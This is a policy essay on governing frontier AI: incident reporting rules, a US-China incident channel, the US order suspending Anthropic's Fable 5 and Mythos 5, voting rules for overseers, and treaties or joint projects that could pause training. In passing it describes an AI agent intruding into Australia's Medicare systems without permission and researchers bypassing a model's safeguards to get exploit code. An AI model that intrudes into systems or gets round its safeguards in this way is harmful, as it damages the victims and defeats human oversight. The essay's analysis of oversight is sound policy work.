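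A deadline's starting point matters as well as its length. A 72-hour rule might have changed nothing if the 72 hours had started only when OpenAI had confirmed the facts. The EU's main cybersecurity law, the NIS2 directive, avoids this problem by requiring an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and usually a final report within a month. A rule like this lets a developer send a warning before it fully understands what happened.

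The American state laws would probably not have helped Australia. New York's 72-hour rule had not taken effect. California's law was in force, but it covers critical incidents, which mostly involve death, injury or a heightened risk of catastrophe. A minor intrusion would probably not qualify. Even if it did, the report would have gone to California, which no rule required to tell Australia.

### What will Australia require?

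On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident. The recommendation on reporting is only that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents that involve agents, according to the text quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) goes further and describes a firm decision to make reporting compulsory.

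The government has not set the deadline. Companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties, according to Head Topics. This is sensible because a company that fears prosecution has a reason not to look hard for incidents. Similarly, American pilots who promptly report an accidental breach of aviation rules usually escape a penalty.

The government also plans an AI safety regulator and is considering a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* lists independent model assessments and published safety frameworks among the other duties under consideration. The offence could conflict with the protection for prompt reports. If a report can be evidence in a criminal case, lawyers will want to check every line before the company sends it, which could bring back the delay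 Australia complained about.

A national law of this kind would help Australia, but a country with no such law could still wait months for an email about an incident. If every country wrote its own law, a developer whose agent had interacted with websites in 20 countries might have to file 20 different reports while still trying to stop the agent. A common form and deadline would save time without requiring any government to give up its own investigation.

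Governments would also have to agree on which incidents must be reported. A threshold based on harm would have excluded the Medicare case, and the developer often cannot judge the harm from outside the victim's computers. A simpler rule would require the developer to tell the affected government whenever an agent gets into somebody else's system without permission. Some reports would be trivial, but the people who run the system can judge that better than the developer can.

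### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In late September 2026, after President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both official statements. The two governments promise the same channel in almost the same words, but the American text uses Trump's term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese text uses "AI".

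The American text does not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Before the summit, the United States had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security, which would be a fairly high threshold for reporting. It was also unclear what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Washington wanted to keep the arrangement small. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

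The best argument for the channel is that one country could mistake an AI accident for an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, imagines AI agents breaking into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He doubts that either government has a clear way to assure the other that it did not order the intrusion.

A hotline message blaming a runaway agent would help, but a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. The message would be more believable if it came before the victim noticed the intrusion, and if the sender handed over the agent's instructions and activity logs. The two countries could agree now on which records to send and how to show that nobody had altered them. The fingerprints that inspectors might use for training records would also work for activity logs.

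Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI security risks and for AI to remain under human control. The next day Trump, who had previously resisted AI rules, told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

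Shenzhen therefore added political backing but no announced procedure. The relationship could also worsen quickly. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts saw new American curbs on AI chips as a threat to the improvement in relations. A technical channel would be more useful if both governments promised to keep it open during trade disputes, when they might be most suspicious of each other.

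### An alert for two or a register for many?

The US-China channel would not have helped Australia. A country outside it could ask for its own channel, but connecting every pair of 30 countries would take 435 channels. With a shared register, each country would need only one connection.

Nuclear safety has one arrangement for urgent warnings and another for sharing lessons. In April 1986 workers at a Swedish power station detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union had announced the accident. Within five months, governments adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others at once, directly or through the IAEA, if an accident could spread significant radiation to them. The IAEA and the OECD's nuclear agency also run a register of lesser events at power stations, so that other operators can learn from them. They restrict access to encourage frank reports.

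AI needs both direct alerts and an incident register, for the same reasons. A direct alert has to be fast so that it can help a government stop an intrusion or avoid retaliating for one. A register can be slower, but it needs as many members as possible to show patterns that no single victim could see, such as agents from different developers repeatedly getting around the same kind of safeguard.

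But a detailed register would also help attackers. A full report on the Medicare case would explain how to break into a website that other governments might have copied. Some of the attackers could work for members of the register. Since 2021 China has required companies to tell its industry ministry about security flaws in their products within 48 hours, and in 2022 Microsoft said this had probably helped Chinese state hackers use previously unknown flaws. The United States keeps some flaws secret for its own intelligence work. Neither country is likely to give the other a list of weaknesses in its infrastructure.

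But withholding everything would be too convenient for governments and developers. Australia published its review's recommendations but not its findings, so other countries can adopt the recommendations without seeing all the reasoning behind them. A sensible rule would give each party the information it needs.

| Recipient | What it gets | When |
|---|---|---|
| Government of the affected country | Everything the developer knows, including the method | Within 24 hours, with updates |
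| Other members of the register | The developer, the dates, the kind of system, and the safeguard that failed in general terms | Within a week |
| Public | The same summary, and the method once it is safe to publish | After a repair, or after 90 days with a written reason for anything still withheld |

The dates should always be public, including when the developer discovered the incident and when it told the victim. They don't help hackers, and in the Medicare case they were enough to show how the 84 days were spent.

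## Who should be able to approve, stop or restart a frontier model?

Test results and incident reports matter only if somebody can act on them. In June 2026 the US government, acting alone on a report about two Anthropic models, ordered the company to cut off foreign users' access to both. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

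### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5, for the general public, refuses many requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 refuses fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who use it to defend software.

The government's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on 12 June. It did not explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check every user's nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. Amazon's cloud business said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", The Express Tribune reported in *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*.

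The government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software flaws and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models found the same flaws and that every model the company tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. If so, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. But Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion, and the government published neither the order nor its reasons, so outsiders could not compare the two sides' evidence.

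On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after the order, and Fable 5's users regained access the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that it says stops Amazon's method more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). No law had required Anthropic to get approval before releasing the model. By stopping Fable 5 and then negotiating its return, the department in effect acquired a power to approve it. Lutnick also said that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for later models (Ghaffary and Eastland,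 *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*).

The legal basis is still partly a guess. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) considers the most likely source to be the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's main authority over exports with both civilian and military uses. The Act lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may help somebody develop weapons of mass destruction. The department has regularly sent such letters to American firms that sell chips or chip-making equipment to China.

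The letter to Anthropic was much broader, because it covered all foreigners everywhere. It applied even to those inside the United States, because American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export. Ghaffary and Eastland describe the order as a requirement to get permission first rather than a ban, but it had the same effect as a ban until permission came. If the department did rely on its power over weapons of mass destruction, that power seems poorly suited to the case, since the known concern was about finding flaws in software.

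Foreign customers lost access to the models when Americans did, but some waited longer to regain it. American companies and government agencies were the first to get Mythos 5 back, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). On 30 June Anthropic was still talking to the US government about readmitting its international partners. The suspension presumably interrupted some of those partners' work on repairing their own software, so it reduced safety as well as costing money. The UK AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, yet the British government had no vote on suspending or restoring the model.

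Anthropic complied but argued that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a model available to hundreds of millions of people. It said that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases, according to Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals*. Other critics complained that Chinese developers had gained time to catch up. OpenAI, which had limited its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, said that such oversight "should not become the long-term default". Just Security wrote that it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic. It noted speculation that the company was a political target, because the Pentagon had already labelled it a supply-chain risk.

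A Fudan University centre in China examined the order alongside Anthropic's policy proposals and asked how far the order exposed a gap between AI companies' safety claims and their interests. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) concluded that the United States could now stop a frontier model but had not settled who should decide, what evidence should be enough, or how the public would know the decision was justified.

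### An agency that can act only on listed failures

Anthropic objected to how the government had used its power, not to the government having that power. Two days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay in favour of blocking or reversing the release of models that do not meet high safety standards (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). OpenAI's plan from the same month, by contrast, would not let the government block a release.

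Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes rules for developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted report and the most capable models, then publish its own assessment.

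A federal agency could act if it found one of four failures:

- the developer had not completed and published the required reports or evaluations;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could seek a fine, or a ban on releasing further models until the developer had corrected the failure. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on a model already in use. Anthropic suggests that, to prevent abuse, the agency might have to ask a court for any of these remedies, and should not act on its own opinion of the risk. If a catastrophe looked imminent, the agency could act first, but the measure would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

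If Congress adopted those limits, the agency could not have recalled Fable 5 on Amazon's finding alone. Anthropic or its evaluator would first have had to conclude that the model posed a significant risk of catastrophe. That requirement would protect companies from a government acting on a grudge or a misunderstanding. But it would also leave the most important judgement to an evaluator the developer had hired, and it might delay the response to a danger discovered between assessments. Anthropic recognises the first problem and suggests that the government rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in high-stakes cases, but it admits that there are not yet enough mature evaluators.

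Governments would still need a common measure of how serious a bypass is. Anthropic has begun to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores four things: how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's method would score low on the first if Anthropic's tests were right. The scale could help governments agree on when to intervene, but they should check the scoring themselves, because the companies drafting it also own the models that governments could stop over a high score.

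A rule about releases also misses models that a company keeps to itself. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, pointed out in Axios that people inside the company could misuse such a model, or it could leak to an adversary. She suggested assessing each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter.

### Treaties that stop training

Two proposals from 2025 would allow intervention earlier, while developers are still training their models. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty whose members would have to include the United States and China. The treaty would set a computing power threshold above which national AI institutes would examine a model at intervals during its development, with access to at least some of its inner workings. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the member states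 would have to make the developer pause.

The treaty therefore separates judging the risk from enforcing the pause. It also requires the developer to convince the institutes that the risk is acceptable. This is demanding, since the British institute itself warns that today's evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues, who quote that warning, do not say how many institutes must agree before a pause begins, although the number could decide whether the treaty stops almost every model or almost none.

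The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research group that considers superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task, likely to cause human extinction. Its technical governance team would regulate training by the number of operations used, rather than judge models one at a time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft agreement under which a council led by the United States and China would ban all training above 10^24 operations. Developers would need approval and monitoring for training between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, and could train smaller models freely.

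The upper limit is one hundredth of the threshold for a frontier model in American state laws. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computing as the ban would allow. The draft would freeze development but let people keep using existing models.

Scher and colleagues would also ban some research, because better methods weaken a fixed limit every year. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three a year. At that rate, after two years a permitted training run of 10^24 operations could produce a model as capable as one that needed 9 × 10^24 at the start. Without the research ban, the council would have to keep lowering the limit until it covered ordinary computers.

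The freeze could last for decades. Conditions for ending it might include years of success in alignment research (work on making AI systems reliably pursue the aims people intend). They might also include strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored development project. If the United States and China both had to agree that these conditions were met, either could prolong the freeze by refusing.

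The plan makes most sense to people who share Scher and colleagues' view of the danger. The team thinks even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify it, and believes nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, which is a reason to stop early. A government that thinks the danger is remote, or that ordinary testing would give enough warning, would see the plan as decades of lost medicine and growth. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would give up the American lead and that no government yet has the political will for it.

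### A request for brakes

Many people who build frontier models want governments to be able to slow development, though most have not called for a slowdown now. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research on their successors. They argued that competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone.

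A request to pause development differs from a power to block one model. If governments hold back only the leading developer, its rivals keep working and may overtake it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together, someone else might catch up in a couple of years, unless they enforced the pause worldwide.

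The signatories did not say who should control the tools for pacing automated research or when to use them, and they disagree among themselves. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes several of their comments. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take and hopes they will not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but prefers having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would like the companies to start designing the tools voluntarily.

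A cap on the size of training runs might not achieve what the signatories want. AI agents could use chips that are running existing models to speed up research, without any single large training run. Governments would then have to limit how companies use AI internally, which is much harder to observe.

| Proposal | Who decides | What triggers a stop | What stops | When it can resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
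| Advanced AI Framework | A US agency, perhaps only through a court | One of four listed failures | New releases; in extreme cases, access to existing models | When the developer corrects the failure |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | National institutes judge; states enforce | An unacceptable risk in a model above a computing threshold | Development of that model | When the institutes accept the risk |
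| MIRI team's draft | A council led by the United States and China | Nothing further; the ban applies from the start | All training above 10^24 operations, and some research | When broad safety conditions are met |
| Pacing the Frontier | Not settled | Not settled | The pace of automated AI development | Not settled |

### How many objections should stop a release?

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty needs a voting rule, as would any other arrangement in which several institutes judge the same model. A hypothetical example shows how much the outcome depends on the rule.

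Suppose five overseers examine a model. Each has a 20% chance of failing to object if the model is dangerous and a 10% chance of objecting if it is safe. Assume for now that their mistakes are independent.

If one objection is enough to stop the release, a dangerous model gets through only when all five overseers miss it, and the chance of that is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. But a safe model gets through only when all five avoid a false alarm. The chance of that is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the rule blocks about 41% of safe models. If the rule requires two objections, a dangerous model gets through when none or only one of the overseers objects. The chance of that is 0.2⁵ + 5 × 0.8 × 0.2⁴, or about 0.7%.

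| Objections needed to stop release | Dangerous models that get through | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 41% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 26% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 67% | 0.001% |

A single overseer of the same quality would let through 20% of dangerous models and block 10% of safe ones. Five overseers do better on both counts if two or three objections are enough to block a model. They can do much worse than one under the wrong rule. For example, if all five must object, most dangerous models get through, even though each overseer alone would catch 80% of them.

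The best number of objections to require before blocking a model depends on how common dangerous models are and how much harm they do. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 models are dangerous. Requiring two objections instead of one lets through about 312 more safe models and 0.32 more dangerous ones on average. Blocking a model on a single objection is worth it only if releasing a dangerous model is at least 970 times as bad as blocking a safe one. Requiring two objections is better than requiring three if releasing a dangerous model is at least 27 times as bad.

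Requiring two objections to block a release is the best rule for anyone whose ratio falls between those figures, which covers a wide range of opinion. Someone who expects a dangerous model to kill everyone would put the ratio far above 970 and let any single overseer block a release. They might well go further and agree with the MIRI team that nobody should be making decisions about individual models at all.

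### When overseers rely on the same test

These figures don't hold if the overseers share a test. If all five followed one test with the error rates above, they would do exactly as well as a single overseer, whatever the voting rule.

Suppose instead that all five follow one shared test in half of cases and judge independently in the rest. The one-objection rule then lets through 10% of dangerous models, about 300 times as many as before, and requiring two objections to block a model raises this to 10.3%. No voting rule can bring the figure below 10%, because the shared test misses 20% of dangerous models and all five follow it half of the time. Even if they share a test in only one case in ten, the one-objection rule lets through about 2%.

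Scholefield and colleagues expect that an institute may get the deepest access only to models developed in its own country, and that the other institutes would then have to recognise its results. This is a practical problem for the treaty, because a vote by a network of ten institutes might rest on the findings of one.

To avoid this, governments could let visiting experts run their own tests at the developer's offices, with inspectors confirming that everyone is testing the same model. A second independent test would probably help more than adding five countries to the vote. But independent tests cannot remove every shared mistake, because no institute will test for a danger that none of them has thought of.

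### One member to stop, several to restart

Governments could make it easier to stop a model than to keep it stopped. Suppose any one of the five overseers can pause a release for 30 days. After that, the release may go ahead if four of the five approve, so at least two must withhold approval to keep it paused.

If nobody changes their mind during the pause, the final result is the same as under the two-objection rule, except that 33% of safe models wait a month before release. Another 8.1% remain blocked. The pause also holds back the 0.6% of dangerous models that only one overseer has recognised, which gives the other four time to study the evidence. It is worthwhile only if they use that time well, because the model will be released after a month if all four repeat their first vote.

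The month's delay would matter most before a developer publishes a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies. A developer can switch off a closed model if a danger appears after release, so a single overseer has less need of the power to delay that release. This makes a good case for requiring two objections to stop a closed model's release, but only one to pause the publication of weights. After a closed model's release, any member could still order an emergency stop for a short period.

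The Advanced AI Framework would similarly let its agency act alone in an emergency, but a court would then have to confirm the order. The court takes the place of the other overseers, though a judge is likely to know much less about hacking than they would.

A 30-day limit would not have shortened the suspension of Fable 5, because the United States lifted its order after 18 days. The other members might still have helped if the United States had been required to show them its evidence. The British institute already knew the model's safeguards and could have said within days whether Amazon's finding changed its assessment. If Anthropic was right, a second opinion might have shown that the alarm was false.

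Even so, the other four members could not have restarted the model by vote, because Anthropic would still have had to obey the American order. A government that hosts a developer will keep its own power to stop that developer's models unless its domestic law binds it to the joint decision. It could more easily promise to give foreign governments its reasons within a few days and to readmit foreign users on the same terms as domestic users. The June order met neither condition.

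### Rivals who object to everything

The calculations so far assume that overseers try to judge honestly. A government might object to every foreign model to give its own companies time to catch up, or approve every model from its own companies. The next table gives the results when one or two of the five overseers vote this way and the others behave as before.

| Overseers | Two objections needed: dangerous models released / safe models blocked | Three objections needed: dangerous models released / safe models blocked |
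|---|---|---|
| All five honest | 0.7% / 8.1% | 5.8% / 0.9% |
| One always objects | 0.2% / 34% | 2.7% / 5.2% |
| One never objects | 2.7% / 5.2% | 18% / 0.4% |
| One always objects and one never does | 0.8% / 27% | 10% / 2.8% |

If one objection were enough to block a model, a single hostile member would block every model. Requiring three objections limits the damage a hostile member can do, but it lets through 18% of dangerous models when a member protects its own companies. No single number of objections handles both problems well, and a body that included the United States and China would probably have both.

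Members could restrict the grounds for objecting instead. The Advanced AI Framework does this by forbidding the agency to act on its own opinion of the risk. Under a similar international rule, a member would have to name a listed danger and provide a test that others could repeat. If the others repeated it and found nothing, the objection would not count. A hostile government would therefore have to find a real weakness, though it could still exaggerate how serious it was.

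This safeguard depends on the developer's cooperation, because the other members cannot repeat a test without access to the model. They would also need to repeat it quickly, because a hostile member might not care whether its objection succeeded if the dispute delayed its rival by a month. Open models have recently trailed the best closed ones by roughly four months, so a 30-day pause could use up a quarter of the leading company's advantage. Members could therefore suspend a government's right to order pauses after several of its objections had failed, but let it keep an ordinary vote.

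### Models that a state uses for defence

A state is unlikely to let other countries switch off a model it uses to protect its power grid or direct its air defences. An enemy could call for a stop just before attacking. Even if the other countries voted in good faith, they would know when the model was out of use and might learn which defences depended on it.

Scholefield and colleagues would ideally apply their treaty to military as well as civilian models, with good reason. Exempting military models could make the treaty ineffective, because if the institutes paused a civilian model, its developer could keep training it under a defence contract and release it to the public later. The exemption would also favour the countries with the largest military budgets, whose models may be among the most dangerous.

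Stopping new training is easier to reconcile with defence than recalling a model already in use. Under the MIRI team's draft, an army could keep its existing AI tools during the freeze but could not replace them with better general-purpose ones. It would have to believe that its rivals were under the same limit, so the arrangement would depend on verification.

For models already in use, governments could agree to go back to an earlier version instead of switching off the whole system. Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout the June suspension. A defence ministry could prepare by keeping the previous model ready and practising the change, so that it would lose some performance but still have a working system.

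Neither arrangement would satisfy a government that considered its newest model essential to winning a war. It would probably accept a joint power over commercial releases and keep the final say over its own armed forces. To keep a paused model from reaching the public through a military exemption, the other members could at least require the developer to get their approval again before any civilian release.

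## Should governments also build frontier AI jointly?

In the arrangements discussed so far, companies build frontier models and governments monitor the companies. Some researchers propose that governments instead build the most capable models together, in one project that also holds the weights, and limit everyone else to less capable models.

The main argument for building frontier AI jointly is older than AI. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for atomic energy to the United Nations. He argued that if only an international authority could lawfully run dangerous plants, such a plant in anyone else's hands would be an "unambiguous danger signal" (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). Inspectors would not have to work out what the owner intended because, as the Carnegie Endowment (2005) explains, a country would be breaking the rules merely by possessing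 an enrichment plant.

The argument is weaker for AI, because an inspector who finds a large data centre cannot easily tell whether it is training a forbidden model. A monopoly on training makes inspection easy only if governments also limit or monitor everyone else's chips.

### A single lawful developer

The boldest design comes from Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do almost any economically useful task as well as people can. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to train models above a computing threshold, which Hausenloy and colleagues suggest setting at 10^24 operations. The MIRI team later chose the same figure for its freeze. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, took about 20 times as much computing.

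Member states would order cloud companies to refuse larger training runs and would check one another's enforcement. Later they would track advanced chips and withhold them from countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans, could continue as before.

Hausenloy and colleagues want one closely watched site because a model may gain dangerous abilities during training, when a test of the finished model would come too late. Staff could abort a training run at the first sign of danger. They would pass background checks, sign secrecy agreements backed by prison sentences, and work on computers cut off from the internet. MAGIC would first try to match existing models with designs it could prove safe, and only then build more capable ones. If the proof failed, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

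Nobody has such a proof, and Hausenloy and colleagues concede that there is little evidence yet for safer designs. They also do not address whether governments would ever agree to the plan. Another problem is that MAGIC would judge its own work. A monopoly makes it easier to spot illegal projects elsewhere, but somebody independent would still have to inspect MAGIC's.

### An American project with allied partners

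Belfield also describes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading Western companies. It would buy the next generation of chips, train one frontier model as a pilot, and build a larger cluster only if the pilot went well. It would not ban private projects, but chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else, so companies would have to join or work on smaller models.

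Belfield considers letting the allies vote by consensus, by simple majority or in proportion to funding. He expects the United States to reject all three, because it could be blocked or outvoted. The United States would therefore make the decisions and the allies could object or leave, so they would pool no authority in Hooghe and Marks's sense. Belfield's closest comparison is the F-35 fighter programme, in which partners' access depends on what they contribute.

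The right to leave is worth little to a country that has already handed over its contribution. Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Belfield himself notes that they had no say in its decisions and that the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war. The Netherlands would be in a stronger position, because the Dutch company ASML makes machines that the partnership would need for every new generation of chips.

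Belfield compares the allied partnership with a private project and one run by the US government alone. He ranks the partnership first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resistance to misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and several assume that the United States would listen to its allies even though it could ignore them.

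### How Intelsat divided control

Intelsat, the international body that built the first global system of communications satellites, gave America's partners real votes. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes it as a model for AI.

The United States could have built the satellite system alone, but it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and a network that reached poor countries, which the telephone company AT&T had little commercial reason to serve. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set up the system with other countries. The government negotiated with Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia and avoided the UN, where it expected poorer countries to want one vote per country. The talks produced interim agreements in August 1964. The United States got favourable terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them later.

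Members put in capital, paid for the service and received a return on their investment. Their votes depended on how much they used the system, estimated at first from international telephone traffic. Forethought puts the American share at 60.1%, with a guaranteed minimum of 50.5%. (A starting share of 61% would fit the rules better. Newcomers could take at most 17% of the votes, which would have cut 61% to 50.6% but 60.1% to 49.9%.)

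On 14 kinds of important decision, the United States also needed partners with another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. For budgets, contracts, launches and satellites, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock. Europe could therefore delay these decisions but not block them permanently. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

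The permanent agreements took effect in 1973 and spread control more widely. The table compares both sets of terms with the AI project in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026).

| | Intelsat, 1964 | Intelsat, 1973 | Proposed AI project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for votes | Use | Use, plus an assembly with one vote per country | Investment |
| US share | 60.1% at first, at least 50.5% | At most 40% | 52% |
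| Who runs or builds it | COMSAT | Intelsat's own managers, fully from 1979 | One or more AI companies under contract |
| Rival systems | Not allowed for members | Allowed under a set procedure | No unapproved frontier training by members |

The United States accepted less control later because it cared most about the early choices, especially which kind of satellite to use, and because it expected its technical lead to shrink. An American lead in AI might grow instead, especially if the project's models speed up research on their successors. The 2026 proposal would require permanent terms within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that came first. If AGI changes the balance of power as much as the proposal's supporters expect, the United States might see no reason to give anything up by the time those terms are due.

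### What would count as a share in AI?

Intelsat's measure of use favored the United States, partly because it also counted domestic calls over 2,000 km, including those to and from Hawaii and Puerto Rico. Use would be an even worse basis for votes in an AI project, because a government could raise its share by having software send the model millions of pointless questions. Votes by computing power would let the United States decide almost everything alone, as discussed earlier. Votes by population would give it only about 4% of the total, so it would stay out.

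The 2026 proposal therefore offers countries a financial stake. The other founding members would be Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which together would get 15% of the equity. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, meaning those that do not train frontier models without permission. Later members and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would get no votes.

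The United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major ones, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members.

The requirement for two-thirds of the votes may be weaker than it looks. If companies bought the whole 23% and the 10% carried no votes either, only the founders could vote. The United States would then have 52 of 67 voting shares, or about 78%, enough to meet the two-thirds requirement alone. Only the second requirement, that six of the nine founders agree, would restrain it, and the voting clause in the proposal's draft treaty omits that requirement. Anyone adapting the plan should restore it. The second requirement also gives the Netherlands a say closer to its real importance than its investment would.

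### The Baruch Plan

Intelsat was a group of allies. The Baruch Plan, the closest governments have come to an international monopoly on a dangerous technology, needed the Soviet Union to take part as well.

The plan would have created an International Atomic Development Authority to manage or own every atomic activity that could threaten world security. The Authority would have controlled the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that produced bomb material, and owned what they made. Only the Authority could have done research on atomic explosives, partly so that it knew enough to recognise cheating. Countries could have done safer work, such as running research reactors, under licence from the Authority.

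Baruch would have spread the dangerous nuclear plants around the world, whereas MAGIC would preferably use one site. He estimated that a country that seized a plant might need 12 months to build a bomb, which would give the others some warning. A government that seized a data centre containing usable weights could run the model the same day.

Baruch's most disputed demand was that no country be able to veto punishment for violations. Under the UN Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto action against any country that breaks the rules, including itself. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," Baruch told the delegates. Many of them privately called this unrealistic, according to Time's *International faces to the sun*.

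The order of the steps was just as contentious. The Soviet Union would have to admit the Authority's staff early on to survey its uranium, while the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls worked. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, soon proposed the reverse, a treaty to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, according to a telegram from the American ambassador in Moscow (Smith, 1946). The United States refused to disarm before there were adequate controls. The Soviet Union would not give up its veto, and it abstained when the UN's atomic commission voted on Baruch's plan on 31 December 1946. The plan was dead by early 1947, according to OSTI's *International control*, a US government history.

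Historians disagree about whether a milder offer could have succeeded. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Baruch took most of his plan from a report by the American officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, which relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. Some historians think he turned a proposal the Soviet Union might have discussed into one it was sure to reject. Others think Stalin wanted his own bomb whatever the terms. Documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* give the second view some support, since they show that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or desirable. But the documents mostly date from late 1946, after Baruch had made his demands, so they can't show how Stalin would have answered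 a milder plan.

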